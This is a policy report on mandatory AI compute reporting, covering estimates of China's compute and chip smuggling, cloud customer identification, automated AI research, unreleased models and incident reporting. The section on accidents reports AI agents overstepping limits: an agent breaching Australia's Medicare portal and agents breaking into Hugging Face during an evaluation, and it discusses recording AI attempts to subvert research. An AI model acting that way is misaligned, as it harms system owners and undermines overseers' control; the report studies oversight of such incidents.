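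## How far would reporting narrow the uncertainty about a rival?

A US reporting law could considerably narrow the uncertainty about China's compute, even though it couldn't compel Chinese laboratories to report. Much of the uncertainty concerns American chips that Chinese companies have rented or smuggled. Cloud companies keep good records of rentals, but records of smuggled chips are scattered and often false. Reports would add the least information about the chips China makes itself and how its laboratories use them.

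### What companies outside China know

Nvidia and AMD know what they have sold to Chinese customers, but they often lose track of chips sold elsewhere. Nvidia usually sells to server makers, whose servers may then be resold through several layers of distributors. Grunewald and Fist argue in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that current rules give exporters a reason to learn as little as possible about later buyers, because an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully. A law that only made chip companies hand over their existing records would therefore miss many of the final owners.

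Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip, which would let BIS track chips beyond their first buyer.

Cloud companies know more about their customers. They have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). With these data they could probably tell whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one, but they couldn't identify the training data without access to the customer's own code and files. American companies could therefore report how a Chinese developer divides its rented compute between training and inference, which a count of chips can't show. But they don't volunteer such information. When ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology,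 asked the four major American cloud companies what percentage of their compute serves Chinese firms, none would say.

Foreign suppliers also know something about Chinese production. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, made two to three million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip) for Huawei. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so with a quarter lost in packaging, that is enough for 750,000 to 1.125 million chips. ChinaTalk counts only about 650,000 910Cs in total, so TSMC's records could in principle cover all of them, although analysts usually list these chips as Chinese-made.

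Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that selling chips inside the United States to a foreign company's American subsidiary isn't an export. But the subsidiary is subject to American law, so Congress could require it to report. Congress could also require American parent companies to report for their subsidiaries abroad, which the 2024 proposal did not clearly do.

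### Where the uncertainty comes from

In April 2026, ChinaTalk added up four sources of compute and estimated that Chinese companies could use 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The first two columns of figures below are ChinaTalk's, in thousands of H100e. The widths, shares and sums are calculated from them.

| Source of compute | Estimate | 90% interval | Width | Share of total width |
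|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460 | 395–570 | 175 | 6% |
| Smuggled chips | 452 | 194–1,345 | 1,151 | 38% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904 | 560–1,100 | 540 | 18% |
| Rented foreign chips | 1,026 | 600–1,800 | 1,200 | 39% |
| Sum | 2,842 | 1,749–4,815 | 3,066 | |

Estimates of legal imports are the most certain because the sellers publish accounts. Most of the remaining doubt is about Nvidia's A100, which the company sold worldwide before it began designing special models for China.

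Huawei's chips make up more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total. For the rest, ChinaTalk relied mainly on company reports. Some of the smaller chip makers plan to sell shares to the public, and their prospectuses could reveal revenue and shipments. Outsiders may therefore get information through Chinese listing rules that they can't get through American law.

The figure for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known cluster and project, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. The biggest variable was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and Oracle. Oracle, an American company, could remove a good part of the uncertainty by reporting on that cluster.

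The ends of ChinaTalk's interval for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. Adding the ends would be right if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, some would probably cancel out. The usual rule for independent errors is to square the widths, add them and take the square root, which gives an interval about 1.8 million H100e wide instead of 3.1 million. ChinaTalk's smuggling interval has the same problem, since its ends are the sums of the low and high ends for 2024 and 2025.

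ChinaTalk didn't calculate how much better data would help, but its figures allow a simple test:

- Exact knowledge of rented chips would remove 1,200 of the 3,066, or 39% of the width.
- Exact knowledge of both rented and smuggled chips would remove 2,351, or 77%.

If both amounts matched ChinaTalk's estimates, the total would be between 2.4 and 3.1 million H100e. That would be 12 to 16% of a world stock of 20 million, compared with 9 to 24% before reporting. If the errors were independent, reporting would reduce the uncertainty less, by 27% for rentals alone and 68% for both.

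No reporting law would achieve this much. If reports removed half of the uncertainty about each of the two sources, the range of the simple sum would narrow by 38%. Reports could also change the estimate. For example, if they showed that Chinese companies rented 1.8 million H100e, the total would rise by almost 800,000.

By the same calculation, exact figures from every Chinese chip maker would narrow the range by only 18%. America's lack of power over Huawei limits estimates of the present stock less than its lack of information about American companies' customers.

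### A second estimate with the same total

A day later, ChinaTalk published another writer's estimate, which started from what Chinese companies do with their chips. It also came to 2.8 million. The two writers didn't compare numbers until they had finished. The second calculation had three steps:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other inference would need about 237,000 H100e running without a break. Chips in service are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so the work requires 431,000.
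2. Training and experiments use about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% use, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, and the work requires 128,000 chips.
3. Together that makes about 558,000 H100e. If only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at a given moment, the whole stock is 2.8 million.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last step multiplies the result by five based on a rough guess. ChinaTalk considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. Choosing 25% would have given 2.2 million, and choosing 15% would have given 3.7 million. The writer accepts that both estimates may be wrong and agree only by chance.

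The two totals may not describe the same thing. The 20% allows for chips in transit or not yet installed, which makes sense for chips that China has bought. But more than a third of the first total is rented chips, and a customer has little reason to rent a chip before it is installed.

American reports could improve some of these inputs. Cloud companies could report how heavily their chips are used, including those that Chinese customers rent, which would be a better starting point than a guess of 10 to 30%. Other inputs would remain weak. For instance, ChinaTalk assumes that Chinese businesses use 40% as much AI compute as American ones, and American companies could report the American amount but couldn't confirm the percentage.

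### Why smuggling is so hard to estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of chips were smuggled into China, with a median of 660,000. The study combines two models, one that counts chips that left legitimate supply chains and another that counts chips on sale in China.

The diversion model starts with public allegations, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment states explicitly that servers worth $510 million arrived. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites.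 The claim that the other 50,000 were diverted is an allegation that no court has confirmed.

Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false reports and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up for smuggling that nobody noticed. Here the range becomes very wide. Suppose that 140,000 H100e of the alleged total really arrived:

| Share of smuggling that investigators detect | Implied total |
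|---|---|
| 80% | 175,000 H100e |
| 25% | 560,000 H100e |
| 10% | 1.4 million H100e |

These results are close to those of the diversion model, which gives a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's median detection rate is about 25%, with an interval of 10 to 80% in its main text and 10 to 60% in a footnote. Epoch AI based the rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured it for chips.

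The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 there were probably between 38 and 150 sellers, and a typical seller might have sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an even wider interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Averaging the two models gives a narrower interval, but the narrowing is fully justified only if the models' errors are independent, and the evidence for both includes several of the same smuggling cases.

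Other estimates provide less of a check than they would if they were independent. Grunewald and Fist estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from them, and Epoch AI based its resale model on theirs. Epoch AI's total is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e, mostly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were newer and faster.

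Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for individual banned chips. Among sellers who gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per individual chip listing, which implies a total of nearly 100,000 chips. Some listings were probably fake, and the largest sellers don't need to advertise.

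A single legal case can shift these estimates a lot. When ChinaTalk added the Supermicro allegations to its model, its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Supermicro is an American company, so a duty to report its largest foreign customers might have drawn officials' attention to the front company sooner. But the employees accused of running the scheme could have filed a false report.

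Notices of each transfer would also help with the detection rate. The notices would give officials a list of where exported chips were supposed to be, and by visiting a random sample of those sites, they could directly estimate the share of chips that is missing. At present, officials hear mainly about smugglers who attract attention.

### What compulsory records have already shown

Customs declarations are a form of mandatory reporting, and they have already exposed some chip smuggling. Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade differ by $3.2 billion, which Juniewicz considers consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

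The two largest cases in Epoch AI's smuggling study imply a price of roughly $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e. At that price, the gap would be about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e, or around 30% of Epoch AI's median for all smuggling. The true number would be lower if some of the servers had no AI chips or if importers declared black-market prices. The estimate also can't be added to the known cases, since both may include the same chips.

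The Chinese records were probably more complete because importers had less to hide. Selling these chips isn't illegal within China, whereas an exporter in Malaysia may be helping to break American law. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of servers falsely declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). This is less than half a percent of the $3.2 billion gap. In November, the government announced a wider review of chips that had passed through the country, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

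So compulsory data can reveal a lot about a rival when two parties record the same transaction and only one has a motive to lie. The evidence is fragile, though, because it came from China's own statistics, which Beijing could stop publishing in such detail. Juniewicz's analysis also appeared almost nine months after the period it covers.

In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security used the Defense Production Act to survey a sample of companies about older-generation chips made in China, according to its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*. Cars, medical devices and many other products use such chips. Asia Times (2024) reported that China's commerce minister complained about the survey in a call with his American counterpart.

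BIS published the results that December. More than two-thirds of the respondents' products probably contained Chinese-made older chips, according to Kharon, a company that analyzes business risks. Nearly half of the companies didn't know whether their products contained any, and only 17% of users could rule it out.

The government learned from the survey about American dependence on a rival's industry, which Chinese production statistics wouldn't have shown. But even a compulsory survey can't get companies to report what they don't know. Their ignorance was still useful to officials, who learned that many companies couldn't have avoided Chinese chips even if they had wanted to. A survey of cloud companies would have a similar problem if they knew who paid the bill but not who owned the customer.

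### Identifying cloud customers

On January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to deal with this problem, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) traces the rule to two executive orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, mainly to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. President Biden's order of October 2023 added duties about AI.

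Cloud companies would have had to:

- verify the identity of foreign customers, and have their foreign resellers do the same
- certify their identification program to the government every year, as Baker Botts explains
- report transactions in which a foreign customer could train a large AI model that might help with malicious hacking

BIS put off deciding how big a model must be to count as "large", and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could include every sufficiently large model. In April 2026, ChinaTalk still listed the rule among measures Commerce had yet to implement.

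The 2024 proposal would have revealed which Chinese companies trained large models on American clouds, including clouds inside the United States. Tan thinks such rentals probably happen but says little is known about them, and the November 2026 rule on remote access covers only data centers abroad. But the proposal wouldn't have shown how much compute Chinese companies rented in total. A cloud company's annual certificate describes its checks and doesn't report how its customers use compute, and a Chinese company that rented chips only for inference might never have appeared in a report.

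To narrow ChinaTalk's range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, the government would need three more facts about each customer: the location of its ultimate parent company, the type of chip it used and the number of chip-hours. The government could easily convert the chip-hours to H100e. For example, a customer that used 21.9 million chip-hours on Nvidia B200s in a quarter of 2,190 hours used the equivalent of 10,000 chips running continuously. Each B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100e, so the customer used about 25,000 H100e.

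These records could also settle a disagreement about whether Chinese companies use the rentals for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that they can, because of communication delays, but Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia. The delay is probably not a serious obstacle, because the chips in a training run communicate mostly with one another and not with the company's offices in China. If Tan is right, American companies already hold some of the best evidence about Chinese AI research.

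### What would stay hidden

American law has much less power over foreign cloud companies. JD Supra, a legal publisher, notes that the 2024 proposal did not on its face apply to them. According to Tan, Tencent has a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s. The proposal would not have covered any of that compute, which is about 37,500 H100e. The United States can attach conditions to the chips it exports, as it now does for some rentals, or ask Japan to collect the data. The House has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS treat remote use of a chip as an export, both abroad and in the United States.

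A reporting duty could also drive away the customers it is supposed to count. Tan suspects that Chinese companies already prefer data centers outside the United States because the US government can gather intelligence more easily inside the country. American agencies can legally obtain information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. If new reports pushed Chinese developers to Japanese or Malaysian providers, American providers would report less Chinese use, and officials might wrongly conclude that China had less compute.

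Shell companies can defeat even a well-designed reporting form. In a case that Grunewald and Fist describe, a company in eastern China wanted 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a local company with its own website and email address, and rented data-center space in case Nvidia came to inspect. The chips stayed there for some weeks and then went to China. A report filed when they arrived in Malaysia would have named a Malaysian owner and given the correct address of the Malaysian data center.

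Chinese production will become harder to follow if Huawei relies less on foreign manufacturers. TSMC's records are useful for chips it has already made, but not for those from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. For now, an error in estimating Huawei's output would hardly change the overall balance, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The same error would matter much more for judging whether export controls are working.

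No American company can say how Chinese laboratories use their own chips. Rented chips make up only about 36% of ChinaTalk's total, and they may be used differently from the rest. A developer might train its models on fast Nvidia chips in Malaysia and serve its users from slower Huawei chips at home. American officials who saw only the rentals would then overestimate how much of the developer's compute goes to research.

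## Which trends and emerging risks would the data reveal?

Reports on chips, customers and suppliers would show directly how fast a country's compute is growing, who controls it and where its supply could fail. They would reveal less about research, because a government could learn how much compute and labor a laboratory used but would have to infer how quickly the laboratory was getting better at improving its models.

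| Trend | What reports would show directly | What they could only hint at |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | Chips installed, clusters planned | Whether the new compute will lead to better models |
| Concentration | Who owns the chips and who rents them | Whether the largest users will shut others out |
| Dependence on suppliers | Sources and stocks of key parts | How well companies would cope if supply stopped |
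| AI doing AI research | Compute and staff used for research | How much faster research is going |
| Unreleased models | Dates and test scores of American models | What a rival is holding back |
| Falling compute needs | Compute a company needed for a given score | How many others could do the same |
| Accidents | Incidents that companies noticed | Incidents that nobody noticed |

Almost every change in the data that should worry an official could also have a harmless explanation. A good reporting form would therefore include the extra figure that helps officials tell which explanation is right.

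### Growth and planned clusters

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the fiscal quarter that ended in July 2026.

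If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, each quarter's sales should be about 26% larger than the previous quarter's. Growth at individual suppliers varies much more. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about two million H100e. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. An official who saw only the doubling might think that Google was building data centers twice as fast.

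Companies should therefore report how many chips of each model they installed during the quarter. These counts would also let officials measure growth in more than one way. Epoch AI estimates that the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity to run AI agents, programs that work through a task over many steps, grew 4.6-fold according to its separate index for inference. Officials could calculate either figure from counts of each chip model, but only one of them from a single total in H100e.

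Reports on planned clusters would give officials the most warning, because a company has to arrange a building, electricity and chips before it can train an AI system. The company would report each cluster's location, power supply, chip model, number of chips and expected opening date.

The computing power of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a data center with four times the computing power of the current largest should open in about 14 months. If a company planned to open one in four months, officials should ask whether it was preparing an unusually large training run.

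The plan might also never be carried out, or the company might want the site to serve customers. Funding is one reason to doubt large plans. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported in June that capital spending at the five largest hyperscalers was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that must borrow to build may not find enough lenders. The form should separate clusters with signed chip orders and a secured grid connection from those that are only planned.

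### Concentration

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But owners often rent their chips to others. Epoch AI's list of record-breaking data centers, for example, gives SpaceX, which bought xAI, as the owner of the first Colossus cluster and Anthropic as its user.

The most useful data would be the chip-hours each ultimate parent company used, on both owned and rented chips, and the capacity it has under contract for future years. Developers' compute needs are growing at different rates. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page puts the growth in this spending at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. If a developer's purchases of compute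 grew fourfold a year while the world's new capacity grew 2.5-fold, its share of that capacity would rise by 60% a year.

Officials should worry if one developer's share of usable compute keeps rising and its contracts leave little for anyone else, because the country's position in AI would then depend heavily on that company's decisions and security. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that if AI replaces most human researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities.

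A rise in the hyperscalers' share of chip ownership is less worrying on its own. It could happen because universities and start-ups now rent chips they would once have bought, which would concentrate ownership without narrowing access. Figures on who uses the chips would show whether this was the reason.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, rather than processor dies. A government that counted only dies would have overestimated how many finished chips could reach data centers.

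Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The study uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to follow chips through the economy. It then models a shock to supplies from Taiwan and a break in trade between the two countries' blocs. The estimate covers semiconductors in general, so officials can't use it to determine how many AI chips China would lose.

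Huawei's output of AI compute is less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that share to fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

Chip makers could report who supplies their dies, memory and packaging, in which country, and how many weeks of stock they hold. Data-center owners could report undelivered orders for each type of chip. At home, it would be worrying if stocks shrank while dependence on one factory grew. Abroad, a surge in Chinese orders for memory might be worrying, because it could mean that Beijing expected supply to be interrupted, perhaps by a conflict over Taiwan.

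Chinese companies might also be buying early because they expect higher prices or new export rules. If memory makers reported their orders from all countries, officials could check whether buyers everywhere were stocking up, which would suggest that they expected higher prices. But American law covers only some of those memory makers, and even the companies it covers may know little about their suppliers' suppliers, as the Commerce Department found when it asked about older Chinese chips in 2024.

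### AI that does AI research

AI models do a growing share of the work of improving AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and for public models it is now up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

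Research also requires good judgment about what to try. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this judgment on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. The model was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, so it could make the same progress with about 43% as much compute. This advantage is recent, since models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

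OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* takes the growth rate in its title from a fit to the recent trend.

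These hours overstate the agents' contribution, because an agent's workday is worth less than a researcher's. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. In November, they could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). But they failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also says that its researchers have more compute than before, which by itself would let them run more experiments.

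The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws a stronger conclusion in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the contributors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress a lot. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. A forecast this important shouldn't depend so heavily on an estimate for one company when the company's records could be used to check the estimate.

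### Why research records would show a change first

To find out whether research has sped up, officials need to know the resources a laboratory uses and the progress it makes. Suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 researchers and 100 million H100-hours of experiments over six months, and finds improvements that halve the compute needed to reach a given test score. Over the next six months, it achieves another halving with 700 researchers and 60 million H100-hours, which is 30% fewer people and 40% less compute.

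The laboratory's records would show this as soon as it had confirmed the second halving. Customers would see nothing until the laboratory had trained, tested and released a new model with the improvements. Even then, they couldn't tell from the model's score whether the laboratory had become better at research or had spent more.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects, and consider four of them promising candidates for confidential reports to government. Two of these are how a company divides its compute among activities and what share of its research spending goes on compute. The third is the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and the fourth is incidents in which an AI system tries to subvert the research.

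A company would report separate compute totals for training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of finished models, and service to customers. Officials should take notice if internal use grew much faster than service to customers, because the company might be using its models to automate research. If both grew at the same rate, the company was probably just getting bigger. Weak customer demand could also cause internal use to outgrow service to customers, so officials would need the customer total as well as the ratio between the two.

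Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 already went to experiments rather than to final training runs or customers, according to Epoch AI. A high share for experiments is therefore not a sign of automation.

The other resource measure is the capital share:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

A laboratory that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its compute use at the same prices and its other spending stays the same, the share rises to 89%. The share would also rise to 89% if rental prices doubled and compute use stayed the same. Reporting chip-hours as well as dollars would show which had happened. Neither figure would show whether the extra compute went to AI agents or to a larger training run, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading the share together with the division of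 compute.

Staff numbers are harder to interpret. They could fall because AI has replaced researchers, or because the company has lost funding or changed its plans. They could also rise during rapid automation. As long as some of the work, such as choosing the direction of research, still requires people, AI can make each of them more valuable and give the company a reason to hire. Steady hiring therefore isn't good evidence that little has changed.

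Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures lag behind automation itself, though they would come before the resulting products. They also describe a case in which AI does everything except set the direction of research, and progress might still be limited by the people who do that. Once AI took over this last task, progress could accelerate sharply while the reported level of automation rose only slightly. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents at OpenAI produced.

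### What companies have offered to report

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. The think tank's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* then made 23 recommendations, including that companies publish information on trends in automation, that Congress legislate on risk management and incident reporting, and that CAISI receive at least $84 million a year.

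A month before the letter, OpenAI asked for a legal duty to report in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Developers would share their measurements of it with CAISI, and outside assessors certified by CAISI would check the measurements periodically. CAISI would develop the methods.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint's apparent list of duties is really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The objection applies to these measurements, since companies can't send CAISI comparable figures until someone decides what to measure. A reporting law could avoid some of the delay by starting with compute and spending, which companies already track, and adding measures of progress later.

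OpenAI has since begun to publish such data voluntarily. Its second *Research acceleration* (2026) post, published in November, has sections on agent use, agent use relative to labor costs, researchers' time, code, experiments and model scores. None of its headings covers how the company divides its total compute between research and customers, which Chan and colleagues consider highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and productivity to competitors. That sensitivity is a good reason to keep mandatory reports confidential. OpenAI also sells the agents whose rapid adoption it describes, so officials should prefer questions that the company didn't choose.

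### Models that companies haven't released

OpenAI was running training experiments on its Astra class of models by July 20, 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. So OpenAI was working with these models at least 45 days before the public could use one. Under the voluntary US framework, officials might have first seen the model on August 4, 30 days before its release.

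Spending on agents is a clue to when OpenAI's staff started using the future GPT-6 Astra. The median researcher's daily use rose from about $150 in early July to roughly $600 in late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that employees had gained access to the model in late July. That is plausible, but a large budget increase or better software for running agents could also explain the rise. A company could easily report the date on which employees first got the model, which would resolve the question.

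The gap between internal and released models affects comparisons between countries because analysts mostly compare released models. The lag between the best internal models is:

internal lag = released lag + time the leader waited − time the follower waited

On December 3, the leading open-weight model, from a Chinese company, was 93 days behind a closed American one. If the American company had waited 45 days to release its model and the Chinese company had released its own immediately, the lag between the companies' internal models would be 138 days. If the Chinese company had instead waited 90 days, the lag would be 48 days. The public gap would understate the American lead in the first case and overstate it in the second. Reports from American companies could show how long the American company waited, but not how long the Chinese company did.

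For each unreleased model above a set level of ability, a company would report the date when employees first used it, its scores on the government's tests and any restrictions on its use. A growing gap between the company's unreleased and public models should concern officials if the company was also increasingly using the unreleased ones for research. Rivals and the public would then see less and less of what the company could do.

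But a company may also delay a release for safety or because it doesn't have enough chips to serve customers. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Reports of such restrictions would help officials recognize when a delay is for safety.

The same episode shows why reporting only total research compute isn't enough. In the week after the restrictions, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. A quarterly report of total training compute would not have shown the cut to the company's most advanced work.

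### Falling compute needs

According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Developers also find ways to train equally good models with less compute. These trends and open-weight releases spread abilities quickly, and Epoch AI expects any ability that appears at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year. In hacking, the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

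A fixed reporting threshold therefore covers less over time. Suppose the training compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. A model with that ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years from now, far below the threshold that the United States proposed in 2024. Training it in 29 days, at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, would then require about 12,600 H100s instead of 101,000.

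Developers could report how much compute they needed to reach fixed scores on tests that the government chose, and how much they had needed a year earlier. Officials could then compare these figures with a register of clusters to estimate how many organizations in the country had enough compute to reach the same scores. The estimate would be rough, because developers can rent clusters, and an organization with enough chips may not know the method.

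A sudden fall in the compute needed to train a model capable of hacking or work on biological weapons would be the clearest reason for concern. The result could be misleading if the developer trained the model on the test questions, so officials should repeat the test with unpublished questions. Even a real improvement may have come from training on a stronger model's answers, in which case developers without access to such a model couldn't use the same method.

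Efficiency gains don't always help small developers, either. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. When an improvement grows with scale like this, the companies with the most compute benefit most. Reports should give the size of the training run in which the company measured the gain.

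### Accidents and late notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A delay of a few months can matter after an accident of this kind, because in that time the Medicare portal's operators couldn't look for the cause or warn others with similar systems. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach in June and reported it at once, officials could have asked, before the second break-in, how the company contained its agents.

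New York's and California's laws set deadlines for reporting critical incidents, but those deadlines depend on the company noticing the incident, and the reports go to state officials. Neither law ensures that a foreign government hears about a breach of its own systems. A better rule would require the company to notify the owner of the affected system as well as the company's own government.

OpenAI's blueprint would require reports of critical incidents involving "deployed models", which might exclude an agent that escaped during an internal test. Chan and colleagues would also have companies record attempts by AI systems to subvert the companies' research, including failed attempts. For each incident, the company would record what the system tried to do, when and in what setting, how staff detected it, how serious it was and why it probably happened.

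Officials should worry if incidents become more frequent or more severe relative to the amount of work agents do. A rise in the count alone would be less worrying. If a company's use of agents and its number of incidents both doubled, the risk per agent-hour would be unchanged, although people outside the company would face twice as many incidents. Better monitoring can also raise the count, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. Companies should therefore report their total agent-hours and the share they monitored along with the incidents.

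Late notice could also damage relations between countries. A government that discovers an unexplained intrusion into its health system has good reason to suspect a foreign intelligence service, and its investigators may look for the culprit in the wrong country until the company that ran the agent reports what happened.

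## How can the reports be made accurate and kept secure?

A government can catch many false reports by asking several companies about the same chips and comparing their answers. This works best when one office can see the whole industry's sales, sites and plans, but a spy who got into that office could see them too. The main way to reduce that risk while still comparing reports is to limit who sees each company's figures.

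### Matching sales, inventories and electricity

Suppose a chip maker reports selling 100,000 H100s to data-center companies in one country, and those companies report installing 80,000. The other 20,000 could be in warehouses, since installation takes months, or the buyers could have resold them. To find out, officials would ask each company for a stock account:

chips at the end of the quarter = chips at the start + chips received − chips passed on − chips retired

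They would check the chips received against the seller's report, and the chips passed on against the next buyer's.

Electricity use provides another check. The servers for 80,000 H100s need about 102 megawatts, before cooling and networking. If the sites drew only 60 megawatts, many of the chips were idle or somewhere else. A company that falsely claimed to be running the missing 20,000 would also have to explain why its utility never delivered the 25 megawatts they need. But meter readings can't show whether an unused chip is in storage or has left the country.

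All this depends on the records being independent. If a data-center company copies the number of chips from the seller's invoice, the two reports will agree even if the chips are somewhere else. Inspectors therefore need to visit some sites and read the serial numbers.

### The Megaspeed gap

Two counts of a company's chips can disagree without showing whether any were diverted, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company accused of diverting chips to China. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records from 2023 to November 2025 list at least 136,000 imported processors, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000, or 37%, unaccounted for.

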